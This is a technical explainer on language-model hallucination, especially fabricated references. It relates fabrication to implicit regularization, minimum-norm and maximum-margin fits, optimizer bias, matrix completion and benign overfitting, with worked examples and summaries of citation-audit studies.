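# Implicit regularization and why overparameterized models produce plausible fabrications

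## Fabricated citations and names, and the proposed explanation

Large language models, the computer programs that write text for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer many questions correctly. But they also produce fabrications, which are specific, plausible statements that are false, such as a reference to a paper that nobody wrote or a wrong birthday for a real person. Researchers mostly call this hallucination.

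Many neural networks are overparameterized, which means that they could fit their training data exactly in many different ways. In many settings, training finds a simple fit even though nobody wrote a preference for simplicity into the procedure. This tendency is called implicit regularization. One proposed explanation of fabrication is that a simple fit fills gaps in the model's knowledge with whatever similar cases have in common, so the result looks right but is false.

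References are a good test case for fabrication because anyone can check whether a paper exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in four large collections of scientific papers. From the rise in untraceable titles since language models came into use, they estimated that papers added to these collections in 2025 would contain about 147,000 invented references.

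### A paper that does not exist

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. GPT-4.1 returned a well-formatted reference to a paper that does not exist, though most parts of the reference have real counterparts.

| Part | What GPT-4.1 wrote | Nearest real counterpart |
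|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, P.; Raghunathan, B.; Sciandra, R.; Sikora, J. | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, co-authors of a 2007 marketing paper on another subject; none given for the other two |
| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | A 2005 paper by Peter Fader and colleagues whose title starts "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves" |
| Journal | Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice | A real journal, give or take a comma |
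| Numbers | 2010, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1–10 | No such article, though the volume does fit the year |

The surnames are correct, but the initials are wrong. The title matches Fader's for four words and then diverges. Niimi inferred these counterparts, since nobody can see which training texts GPT-4.1 drew on, but this much overlap would be an odd coincidence.

### How a language model learns

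A language model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, of which large models have billions. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The parameters start out random. Training then runs the model over an enormous body of text, including web pages, books and scientific papers, and compares its probabilities at each position with the token that actually follows.

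The measure for this comparison is the cross-entropy loss. If the model gave the actual next token a probability p, the loss at that position is −log p, and training tries to lower the average over all T positions:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of 6.9. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, then makes that change. The loss does not depend on whether the training text is true, so a false sentence counts as much as a true one.

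The model generates text using the same mechanism. Software gives the model a prompt, draws one token at random according to the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and repeats. With some settings, it always picks the most likely token instead. Either way, the probabilities add up to one, so the software always gets a token. A model that has stored nothing about an article's page numbers still has a probability for every digit. Each new token also depends on those before it. For example, "Customer" is a plausible next word after "RFM and CLV: Using", whether or not such a title exists.

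A model will also produce "I don't know" if those tokens are likely enough. Developers influence how likely they are in later stages of training, when they reward some kinds of answer over others.

### Arbitrary facts and facts that follow a rule

Some of what a model must predict follows a rule, so a model that has seen enough sums can work out 48 + 17 without having seen that sum. A stranger's birthday, however, is an arbitrary fact that cannot be inferred from other facts, and a million other people's birthdays are almost no help in predicting it. Without storing the date, the best a model can do is give each day a probability of about 1/365, for a loss of log 365, or roughly 5.9. Training can lower this loss further only by storing the date in the parameters. If training does not do this, a date sampled from the model's probabilities will still be well formed, but it will be wrong 364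 times out of 365.

A reference contains both facts that follow a rule and arbitrary facts, and in some of its errors GPT-4.1 got an arbitrary fact wrong but still followed the rule. In another of Niimi's examples, GPT-4.1 credited the computer scientist Ian Goodfellow and several real co-authors with a review of generative adversarial networks in volume 66 of *Communications of the ACM*, dated 2023. The nearest real article appeared in that journal in 2020, in volume 63. The journal publishes one volume a year, so 66 is the correct volume number for the incorrect year. GPT-4.1 similarly moved a 2022 paper on "switch transformers" to 2023 and to volume 36 of a conference series whose 2020 volume was number 33.

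The false year may have come from the prompt. Niimi's prompt asked for "recent" papers and included a template with 2023 as the sample year, and all four of the flawed records that Niimi sets beside their originals are dated 2023. Niimi infers that GPT-4.1 generates a year based on when research on the topic was most active, but copying from the template would explain these four cases just as well.

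### What the citation studies found

An explanation of fabricated references has to account for five features. First, fabrication is more common where there is little training text. Second, the parts of a fabricated reference are mostly real, but their combination is new. Third, the reference has the correct form, and fourth, the output contains no sign that it is fabricated. Fifth, fabrication varies enormously between models.

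Niimi's experiment examines the effect of sparse training text most directly. GPT-4.1, without access to a search engine, generated 100 references, five on each of twenty computer-science topics. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) reported the first results, and the later paper reanalyses the same references, so the two count as one experiment. Niimi looked up each reference by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 referred to a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper. For 81 of the references to real papers, Niimi then scored how closely the generated record resembled the true one and compared that score with the paper's citation count, a proxy for how often the record appears in the training text. The score rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). A fitted curve passed its halfway point at about 90 citations,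 and near-verbatim records began at 1,248.

That upper threshold is somewhat doubtful because it is just the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect records. The four flawed records above all belong to papers with more citations than that, from 2,613 up to 19,612 for Goodfellow's. Near-verbatim recall is common in this sample above a thousand or so citations, but it is not guaranteed. The prompt also matters, because it required five papers per topic and allowed no explanation, which Niimi describes as effectively disabling "I don't know". GPT-4.1 could leave single fields blank, but it could not decline to give a reference.

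Other studies find the same dependence using different methods. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders. It fabricated 4 of 68 references on major depression, which has a vast literature, but 17 of 60 on binge eating disorder and 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models across 40 branches of computer science and found that the share of invented references rose with the claimed year of publication, from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. New papers have had little time to be mentioned elsewhere, and some were published after the training text was collected.

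Frequency also seems to affect which parts of a single reference are accurate. In Niimi's data, titles and first authors become accurate at fairly low citation counts, co-authors and journals only at around a thousand citations, and volume and page numbers stay unreliable. Running text usually names a paper by its title or first author, while a fourth author rarely appears outside reference lists. A much larger audit found a similar pattern for authors. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list only 52%. When the list was wrong, the first author was typically correct and the rest were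 invented. The high accuracy for years is another reason to doubt that models in general fail to learn them.

Several studies have found that fabricated references recombine real parts. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) found that when OpenAI's early chatbots invented a journal article, they made up the journal too in only 2% of cases. In the published papers that Zhao and colleagues examined, the names on invented references were 22% less likely than usual to match any real researcher. Those that did match belonged to people with 69% more publications than researchers credited on comparable real references. The author lists therefore mix invented names with prominent ones. Xu and colleagues found that every reference Grok 4 gave them on artificial intelligence was invalid, and that most were stitched together from the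 example papers in the prompt.

Models are also more likely to repeat a real reference than an invented one when asked the same question again. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave each prompt to ten models three times. References that a model gave only once matched a real paper in 29% of cases, compared with 89% for those it gave at least twice. Topaz and colleagues found similar instability. Fifty of their 69 passages had been published with a fabricated reference, and the models almost always made up a different one instead of reproducing it.

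Walters and Wilder found the same kinds of formatting errors in real and invented references, so neat formatting does not indicate that a reference is real. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, scored the reasoning summaries that GPT-5.5 produces alongside its answers. At a given effort setting, reference lists were no more accurate when the summaries expressed more doubt.

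Fabrication rates vary so much that no single figure describes language models. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, but those figures are now out of date. Naser's audit of 69,557 references found rates from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. However, Naser counted a reference as fabricated if it scored below a strict matching threshold, and 58% of the failures were probably real papers cited inaccurately. A looser threshold narrows the range to between 9% and 24%. The totals also seem to include prompts in which models chose from a supplied list of real papers, which would lower the rates. The ten models tested were small or mid-range.

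Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated only if its title matched no indexed paper. They found an even wider range of fabrication rates, from 10% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. The rate was 35% for the five models they tested that were first released in 2026. Mobini and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, without search, for 20 references for each of 1,000 papers. They could verify 78% of the references at low reasoning effort and 85% at high. More than half of those they couldn't verify at high effort were possible matches. Fabrication has become rarer in the best models, but it still occurs.

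### The argument in four premises

The proposed explanation takes four steps.

1. The model can fit its training facts exactly, with room to spare.
2. Among the possible fits, training settles on a simple one.
3. Where the data do not fix an answer, the simple fit supplies one from what similar cases share.
4. The model gives that answer as a specific claim and does not abstain.

Researchers can estimate whether a model has spare capacity by comparing the number of bits it can store with the number needed for the arbitrary facts in its training text. A birthday, for example, takes about 8.5 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 365). If the facts need more bits than the model can store, no exact fit exists, so a preference among exact fits cannot apply. Fabrication would then seem to result from insufficient capacity. GPT-4.1's poor recall of obscure papers does not settle whether capacity is the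 problem, because a model can predict a reference well in the document where it originally appeared and still fail to produce it when someone asks by topic.

The claim that training favors simple solutions has no clear meaning until "simple" is defined. It could mean, for example, that the parameters are small overall, or that a few underlying patterns can reproduce the learned tables of numbers. Researchers can choose a measure in advance, train a network until it fits the data exactly, and compare the result with other exact fits of the same data. The claim fails if the trained solutions are no simpler than the others, and it is weakened if it holds only when the measure is changed for every new architecture.

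Of the four steps, the one from simplicity to plausible filler appears best supported, but the evidence does not show that a preference for simplicity causes the fabrications. Invented papers are attributed to real journals and prominent people, and the premise would be false if invented details bore no relation to neighbouring records. However, a plain frequency table of journals by subject, with no preference for simplicity, would also put an invented marketing paper in a marketing journal. Testing the premise requires strengthening or weakening the preference for simple fits, keeping the data the same, and checking whether the fabrications change. If they do not, the preference is not the cause. The premise also has to be that the fit supplies a probability distribution over answers, from which sampling picks one. A fit that supplied one fixed answer for each gap would repeat the same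 invention on every run, and Naser's models mostly did not.

The argument is weakest in explaining abstention, because a preference for simple fits does not by itself stop a model from declining to answer. Topaz and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52% of their requests, with the stated reason that it could not supply reliable bibliographic details, while most of the other models never declined. Two networks could lack the same facts and be able to generate the same plausible substitutes, yet one might still decline. A model that abstained whenever it lacked the fact would refute the premise outright. Claude Opus 4.8 does not meet that standard, since 21% of the references it did supply were fabricated, but its refusals show that the tendency to answer varies between models and needs a separate explanation.

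## How training selects one solution among many

The second premise is that training selects a simple solution from the many that fit the data exactly. This has a short proof for linear models, and a small example shows which answers such a model extends from people in its training data to people it has not seen. Researchers have proved less about networks that predict text, where the meaning of "simple" depends on the optimizer and the architecture.

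### Infinitely many exact fits

A linear model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are two features and one training example, in which both features equal 1 and the correct answer is 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit this example exactly, including (1, 0), (½, ½) and (100, −99). For a new input with features (1, 0), these three pairs of weights predict 1, ½ and 100, respectively.

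The same thing happens whenever a linear model has more weights than examples. Suppose the n examples are the rows of a matrix X, with one column for each of d features, and the correct answers are a list y. An exact fit is a list of weights w that satisfies Xw = y, which is n equations in d unknowns. At least one exact fit exists as long as no example is a linear combination of the others. If d is larger than n, some nonzero v satisfies Xv = 0, so adding any multiple of v to an exact fit leaves every training prediction unchanged and gives another exact fit.

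### Why gradient descent reaches the smallest fit

Suppose training minimizes the squared error ½‖Xw − y‖², where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). The gradient is Xᵀ(Xw − y), where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. This is a sum of the training examples, each multiplied by the model's current error on it. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of that sum from the weights at every step. If the weights start at zero, they are always a weighted sum of the training examples, so w = Xᵀa for some list a of n numbers.

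Only one exact fit has this form. Substituting w = Xᵀa into Xw = y gives XXᵀa = y, so a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y and

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

This fit also has the smallest weight norm. Any other exact fit equals w + v for some nonzero v with Xv = 0, and v is perpendicular to w because v · w = (Xv) · a = 0. By Pythagoras's theorem, ‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², which is larger than ‖w‖². Gradient descent from zero therefore ends at the minimum-norm solution, which is (½, ½) in the example with two weights.

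The squared error has no penalty for large weights, yet gradient descent started from zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest weights. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in their survey *Deep learning*, call this perhaps the simplest example of implicit regularization. They note that any step size leads to the same fit, provided that the procedure converges. The starting point does matter, because gradient descent reaches the exact fit closest to the starting weights. The training data have no effect on the weights' component along v, so that component keeps its starting value.

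### One shared feature and many unique ones

Suppose a model has to answer a yes-or-no question about people, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. Each person has one feature that everybody shares and one unique feature that equals 1 for that person and 0 for everyone else. Train the model on n people whose answers are all +1, and call the weight on the shared feature s. To fit a person exactly, the weight on that person's unique feature must be 1 − s, so the squared length of all the weights is

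s² + n(1 − s)²

With s = 0, the model memorizes each person separately and the squared length is n. With s = 1, the model uses only the shared weight and the squared length is 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2s − 2n(1 − s) = 0, so the minimum is at s = n/(n + 1), slightly below 1.

If a person was not in the training data, their unique weight started at zero and never received an update, so the model's prediction for them is just the shared weight. That is 2/3 after training on two people and 0.9 after nine. When the answers differ between people, the same calculation gives a shared weight of the sum of the answers divided by n + 1, where n is the number of people in the training data.

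| Answers in training | Prediction for a new person | Unique weights of the trained people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 yes | 2/3 | 1/3 each |
| 9 yes | 0.9 | 0.1 each |
| 8 yes, 1 no | 0.7 | 0.3 for each yes, −1.7 for the no |
| 5 yes, 5 no | 0 | 1 for each yes, −1 for each no |

In every row, the model fits all the people it was trained on exactly. When the question is whether a person is younger than 120, the training answers agree and the model extends them to new people. When the question is whether the person was born on an even-numbered day, the training answers almost cancel out, so the prediction for a new person is near zero. This simple model therefore predicts hedging on arbitrary facts, which makes confident fabrications hard to explain with it.

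A third kind of feature, shared by papers in the same field, lets the model use similar cases to make a prediction. Suppose the training data contains nine marketing papers, all in marketing journals (+1), and nine chemistry papers, all in chemistry journals (−1). The answers sum to zero, so after adding one feature for each field, the weight shared by all 18 papers is 0. The marketing weight is 0.9 and the chemistry weight is −0.9, so the model predicts that a new marketing paper is in a marketing journal.

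The example also extends to questions with many possible answers. The model now has one output for each day of the year, with a target of 1 for a person's birthday and 0 for the other days. A new person's score for a day is the number of people in the training data born on that day, divided by n + 1. With 3,650 people, ten for each day, every day scores 10/3,651, or very nearly 1/365. The minimum-norm fit here reproduces a frequency table, so we can't tell from plausible filler which of the two produced it.

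*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found the same split between shared and memorized answers in an experiment with 3,000 synthetic examples. In 90% of them, a clear but unreliable feature agreed with the correct answer. Large models used that feature for the majority and memorized the exceptions individually. As the models grew, their average error on new data fell, but their error on the worst-served group leveled off at about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. Large models no longer had this disadvantage when exceptions were as common as the rule, which made the feature uninformative. The paper's explanation is that each memorized example adds to the norm, so the exact fit with the smallest norm memorizes as few examples as possible.

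### Sampled and confident fabrications

A model that spreads its probability over many answers can still produce a specific false statement, such as a birthday drawn from 365 almost equally likely dates. This is a sampled fabrication. In a confident fabrication, the model gives most of its probability to one wrong date. A reader cannot tell the two apart from a single answer, but asking again often reveals which it was, because usually only a sampled date changes.

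Sampled and confident fabrications also need different explanations. A sampled fabrication requires only that the model spread probability over many answers and not abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes fabrication in roughly this way, as guessing under uncertainty. For a confident fabrication, something must raise the probability of one wrong answer far above that of the others.

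There is good evidence that networks' predictions tend toward a constant on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, and tested them on inputs increasingly different from the training data. The predictions moved toward the best single guess a model could make without seeing the input. For classification, that guess is the frequency of each answer in the training data. The internal signal from an unfamiliar input shrank as it passed through the layers, so the parts of the network that do not depend on the input determined the output. This resembles the shared-feature example, in which a new person's unique weight contributes nothing. The pattern had exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

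A later experiment found the same behavior in a language model. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to questions outside the model's knowledge were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half of those answers were B and half were C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's answer probabilities came to an even spread in the first version and to a 50/50 split between B and C in the second. The model learned these default probabilities from the answers to the unfamiliar training questions, not from the answers to all the training questions.

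The experiment also included open-ended trivia questions. When the training answer to every unfamiliar question was "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that answer to new unfamiliar questions. Depending on its training data, a model can therefore learn "I don't know" as a common answer to unfamiliar questions, just as it can learn a journal name.

Models also make confident errors. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers to questions whose correct answer the model had stored, and found that 9% to 43% of them came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. These errors are failures to use a stored fact, so they are weak evidence about facts a model never stored. Naser's finding that unrepeated references were more often false is more relevant, because it suggests that many invented references are sampled.

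### Maximum margin under cross-entropy

Language models minimize cross-entropy instead of squared error, which changes the prediction. Once a linear model ranks every correct answer first, doubling all its weights makes its probabilities more extreme and lowers the loss further. No finite weights minimize the loss, so the weights keep growing, and the prediction concerns the direction in which they grow.

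When there are two possible answers, a single score can represent the difference between the score for yes and the score for no, and the probability of yes is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The margin on an example is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one. Gradient descent approaches the direction that makes the smallest margin in the training data as large as possible for weights of a given length. This is also the direction of the shortest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, so the solution is again a minimum-norm one. Bartlett and colleagues present a theorem in which the weights after t steps equal log t times this solution, plus a remainder that grows no faster than log log t. Training ten times as long therefore lengthens the weights by only a fixed amount.

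In the shared-feature example, the maximum-margin solution is the same as the minimum-norm solution in the table, but the weights now keep growing, which multiplies every score. With five yes and five no answers, the new person's score is zero and stays zero as the weights grow, so the model gives each answer a probability of 50% however long training continues.

When the split is uneven, training can turn a modest majority among the people in the training data into a confident answer about a new person. With six yes and three no answers, the new person's score is 0.3 times the margin on the people in the training data. When that margin reaches 10, the new person's score is 3 and the probability of yes is 95%, although only 67% of the people in the training data had that answer. More training pushes the probability toward 100%.

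This matters much less for birthdays. Suppose that 20 of the 3,650 people were born on January 1, twice the average for a day. For a new person, that date leads an average date by only 10/3,651 of the trained margin, or about 0.3%, so the distribution stays almost flat unless the weights become very large. The linear theory therefore predicts that a model will fabricate dates and page numbers almost at random, but will confidently give the common value for attributes that have one, such as the journal of a marketing paper. If so, repeating a prompt should produce the same wrong journal but different wrong page numbers.

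Part of the theorem extends to deep networks that are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. *Position* (2026), an essay on how machine learning research should proceed, summarizes work showing that the margins of such networks kept growing on two standard image datasets after the networks had fitted every training example.

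### Different optimizers, different norms

The results above are about plain gradient descent, but transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are usually trained with Adam or one of its variants. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) summarizes results on linear classification in which Adam has a different bias. Gradient descent maximizes the margin relative to the Euclidean length of the weights, while Adam tends toward the largest margin relative to the largest single weight. Boosting, an older method that changes one weight at a time, maximizes the margin relative to the sum of the absolute weights.

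In the shared-feature example, a new person's score depends heavily on the choice of norm. The table gives this score when the people in the training data have a margin of 1.

| Answers in training | Euclidean length (gradient descent) | Sum of absolute weights (boosting) | Largest single weight (Adam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 yes | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 yes, 1 no | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 yes, 5 no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

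In the last column, a single exception stops the rule from spreading at all. To fit the exception, the exception's unique weight must cancel the shared weight and add another −1, so any positive shared weight makes the largest weight bigger than 1. With a shared weight of zero, no weight exceeds 1. Under the sum of absolute weights, the rule spreads at full strength because one large correction adds little to the sum.

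All three norms predict hedging when the answers are evenly balanced. When most people share an answer, the predictions range from complete hedging to full confidence, depending on the norm. Anyone who argues that "simplicity" leads to confident fabrication therefore has to specify which norm they mean.

Muon, a newer optimizer that developers now use for some large language models, replaces each update to a matrix of parameters with one that has the same directions but equal strength in all of them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* that in a one-layer transformer, Muon approaches the largest margin relative to the spectral norm, the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input. They train two parts of the transformer in separate phases and assume that the correct next token, or a token that points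 to it, already appears in the context. This setup differs from ordinary pretraining, but the result is direct evidence that the optimizer affects which solution a transformer reaches.

### What next-token prediction adds

In ordinary classification each input has one correct label, but in text the same context can come before different tokens. For example, "The meeting is on" might occur four times in the training text, three times before "Monday" and once before "Friday". *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) shows that in this case the weights gradient descent reaches have two parts.

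One part of the model's weights settles at finite values. If "Monday" followed a context three times as often as "Friday", this part makes their scores differ by log 3, or about 1.1, so the model gives them 75% and 25% of the probability. The other part grows without limit in the direction that maximizes the margin between tokens that followed a context and tokens that did not, which lowers the probability of every token that never followed the context.

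This fits sampled fabrication well. If a new context resembles contexts from training, a model with these weights should rule out words that never occur in that position and spread its probability over the ones that do. The output then has the right form but arbitrary content. Applying the result to new contexts goes beyond the theorem, however, which covers only contexts that occurred in training. Thrampoulidis also assumed that the contexts' numerical representations (embeddings) are fixed and that only the final layer learns. A sufficient condition for the result is that each embedding has more dimensions than there are distinct contexts. No large language model comes close to meeting this condition, although nonlinear models may need fewer dimensions.

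*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) lets the embeddings vary too, which replaces the Euclidean norm with the nuclear norm. In the paper's analysis, the embeddings of contexts with the same set of possible next tokens end up pointing in the same direction, even if those tokens differ in frequency. This pattern also appeared in a four-layer transformer trained on simplified children's stories, with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts.

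However, biographical facts may not behave like "The meeting is on". A context that contains a person's full name usually comes before just one birthday, so there are no frequencies to match, and only the growing, maximum-margin part remains. Thrampoulidis considered it essentially improbable that every context in real text would have a single continuation. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) instead emphasize that long contexts are almost always unique, so most of the training signal in a modern model comes from contexts with a single continuation.

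They then asked whether a network would still learn which contexts resemble one another. In their simplest experiment, they trained transformers on 800 examples, each made up of an identification number, a shade of a color and a variety of a shape, to predict one of eight labels such as "red circle". Nothing in the labels indicates that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue square. Early in training, around the 30th pass over the data, the transformers' internal representations nevertheless reflected these similarities. By the 10,000th pass, the representations in the larger models had moved toward placing all eight labels equally far apart.

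Training itself can create the similarity that lets a model draw on related cases, but that similarity can fade as training continues. Large language models make far fewer than 10,000 passes over most of their training text, so for rare facts they are probably closer to the early phase. If so, theorems about infinitely long training would not describe the relevant stage, and stopping well before that limit would make plausible filler more likely.

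### The objection that no norm fits

The results so far all describe simplicity as a small norm or a large margin, but a well-known counterexample comes from matrix completion, in which a model fills the gaps in a table of numbers. We can train a simple network to do this by writing the table as a product of two matrices, W = W₂W₁, and adjusting both until the known entries are correct. The rank of a table is the smallest number of patterns, each a column multiplied by a row, that add up to the table. Gradient descent from a small random start tends to find tables of low rank, even when the two matrices are large enough to produce any rank.

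Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that this procedure minimizes the nuclear norm. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) cast doubt on the conjecture. When too few entries were known for nuclear-norm minimization to recover a low-rank table, training a product of matrices came closer to the true table, which suggests that training is more strongly biased toward low rank than nuclear-norm minimization is.

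Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, then found a case in which a small norm and a low rank are incompatible. Their table has two rows, (x, 1) and (1, 0), and only x is unknown. If x is 0, the table's two singular values, which measure the strength of its patterns, are both 1. If x is 10, they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so a single pattern accounts for almost all of the table. The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, and keeping any other norm near its minimum also confines x to a limited range. But the table approaches rank 1 as x goes to infinity. Razin and Cohen proved that, with probability at least one half over random starts, gradient descent with infinitely small steps sends x toward infinity as the error on the known entries approaches zero.

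The unknown entry represents a fact that the model never saw. Minimizing the nuclear norm would set it to 0, which is a hedge, but training the product of two matrices makes it keep growing. The prediction that models hedge on untaught facts therefore does not automatically carry over from the linear model, even to a two-layer network with no nonlinearity.

Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, reconciled much of the earlier disagreement. They call the known entries connected if any one can be reached from any other by moving between known entries that share a row or column. In their experiments with small random starts, training found the lowest possible rank when the known entries were connected. It found the smallest nuclear norm when the entries formed separate, fully known blocks, and generally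 found neither in other disconnected cases. Razin and Cohen's three known entries are connected, so the drift toward low rank is expected under this account. Their objection refutes the claim that a single norm explains all cases, but not the broader claim that training prefers simple fits.

Gradient descent may not be responsible for the preference. If most exact fits were simple, drawing parameters at random until a set fit the data would work as well as training. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods for products of matrices. It proves that as the matrices get wider, random exact fits become no better than chance at predicting unseen data, while earlier theorems show that gradient descent still does well. As the number of matrices grows, however, random exact fits improve until they recover the table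 perfectly.

The training procedure selects the solution in wide, shallow networks, but in deep ones the architecture alone can largely determine it. Both effects count as implicit regularization, but changing the optimizer might do little to reduce fabrication in deep networks. Experiments with ordinary neural networks conflict on how much the optimizer matters.

### Matching the norm to the target

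Even a real preference for simple fits helps only if the truth is simple in the same sense. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) give an extreme demonstration in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on new data only much later. The training error is near zero throughout this delay, so it cannot explain the improvement.

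One family of norms blends the sum of the absolute weights with the largest absolute weight. These norms can be used to choose among exact fits in a linear model with far more features than examples, no noise and a sparse target, meaning that only a few features matter. On one side of a threshold in the family, the exact fit with the smallest norm recovers the target perfectly. On the other side, the smallest-norm fit has an error as large as that of a model whose weights are all zero. Both fits have zero training error, and the norms on either side of the threshold can be almost identical.

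When the number of features is only proportional to the number of examples, the effect is more gradual. The late gain in accuracy grows as the norm moves from the Euclidean length toward the sum of absolute weights, and as the target becomes sparser. The paper's experiments with transformers that learned modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock) agreed qualitatively with the theory. So a minimum-norm fit can be exactly right or useless on new data, depending on how well the norm suits the target.

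Real text mixes regular patterns with details that follow no pattern, and one norm may not suit both. In *Implicit Regularization Leads to Benign Overfitting for Sparse Linear Regression*, Zhou and Ge (2023) studied a sparse target with random noise in the answers. Minimizing either the Euclidean length of the weights or the sum of their absolute values does not give a good exact fit there. Zhou and Ge did much better by writing each weight as the sum of an ordinary parameter and a difference of two squared parameters. Plain gradient descent first learned the sparse pattern with the squared parameters and then used the ordinary ones to fit the noise.

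No choice of norm can recover an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, the way a better norm can recover a hidden rule from few examples. In the shared-feature example, a new person's unique weight appears in none of the training equations, so the training data contain no information about its correct value. The norm can change only how the model distributes its guesses about the birthday.

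## What benign overfitting and double descent say about unseen facts

A model that fits its training data exactly also fits the noise in it, such as wrong labels. Large neural networks often fit noisy data exactly and still predict well on new data, although textbooks used to warn that such models would predict badly. Research on why this happens matters for fabrication because an arbitrary fact resembles noise, in that nothing else in the data predicts it.

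Benign overfitting means a model fits noisy training data exactly while its error on new data approaches the lowest error any model could reach. In double descent, error on new data falls as model size increases, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit the training data (the interpolation threshold), and then falls again. The second fall can stop far above the lowest possible error, so double descent can occur without benign overfitting.

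### How weak directions absorb noise

Suppose the correct answers are a linear function of the features plus random noise with variance σ². A model's excess error is its squared error on new data minus that of the best linear model. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when the minimum-norm solution has a small excess error.

The result depends on how much the data vary in different directions, where a direction is a weighted combination of features. Call the variances along the main directions λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on, from largest to smallest. Two "effective ranks" describe the directions that remain after the k strongest:

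r(k) = (sum of λᵢ for i > k) / λₖ₊₁

R(k) = (sum of λᵢ for i > k)² / (sum of λᵢ² for i > k)

If N directions remain and all have the same variance, both ranks equal N. If a few of them dominate, both are much smaller.

Let n be the number of training examples and k* the smallest k for which r(k) is at least a certain constant times n. This separates k* strong directions from a long tail of weak ones. When k* is well below n, the expected excess error due to noise is, up to constant factors,

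σ² · (k*/n + n/R(k*))

The first term is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n noisy examples. The second is the error from the noise that the model stores in the weak directions.

A rough calculation shows why the second term can be tiny. Suppose there are N weak directions, each with variance λ. The weak part of a training example has a squared length of about Nλ. To store an error of size e on that example, the model adds e/(Nλ) times the example's weak part to its weights. A new example's weak part points in an almost unrelated direction, and the inner product of the two is typically about λ√N. So the stored error shifts the new prediction by only about e/√N. Over n independent errors with variance σ², the squared shifts add up to nσ²/N, which is the second term.

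With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and a million equally weak ones, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.001. If we ignore the constants, storing all the noise adds about 1% of the noise variance to the error. With only 10,000 weak directions, the second term would be 0.1.

The theorem's upper bound also includes the error in learning the true pattern. To keep that error small, the total variance of all the directions must be small compared with n times the variance of the strongest one. Benign overfitting therefore requires far more weak directions than examples, but little total variance in them. These requirements are hard to meet together. If the number of directions is infinite and their variances shrink as k^(−α), up to logarithmic factors, overfitting is benign only when α is exactly 1 and the logarithmic factor is right. They are much easier to meet when the number of directions is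 finite and grows faster than the number of examples.

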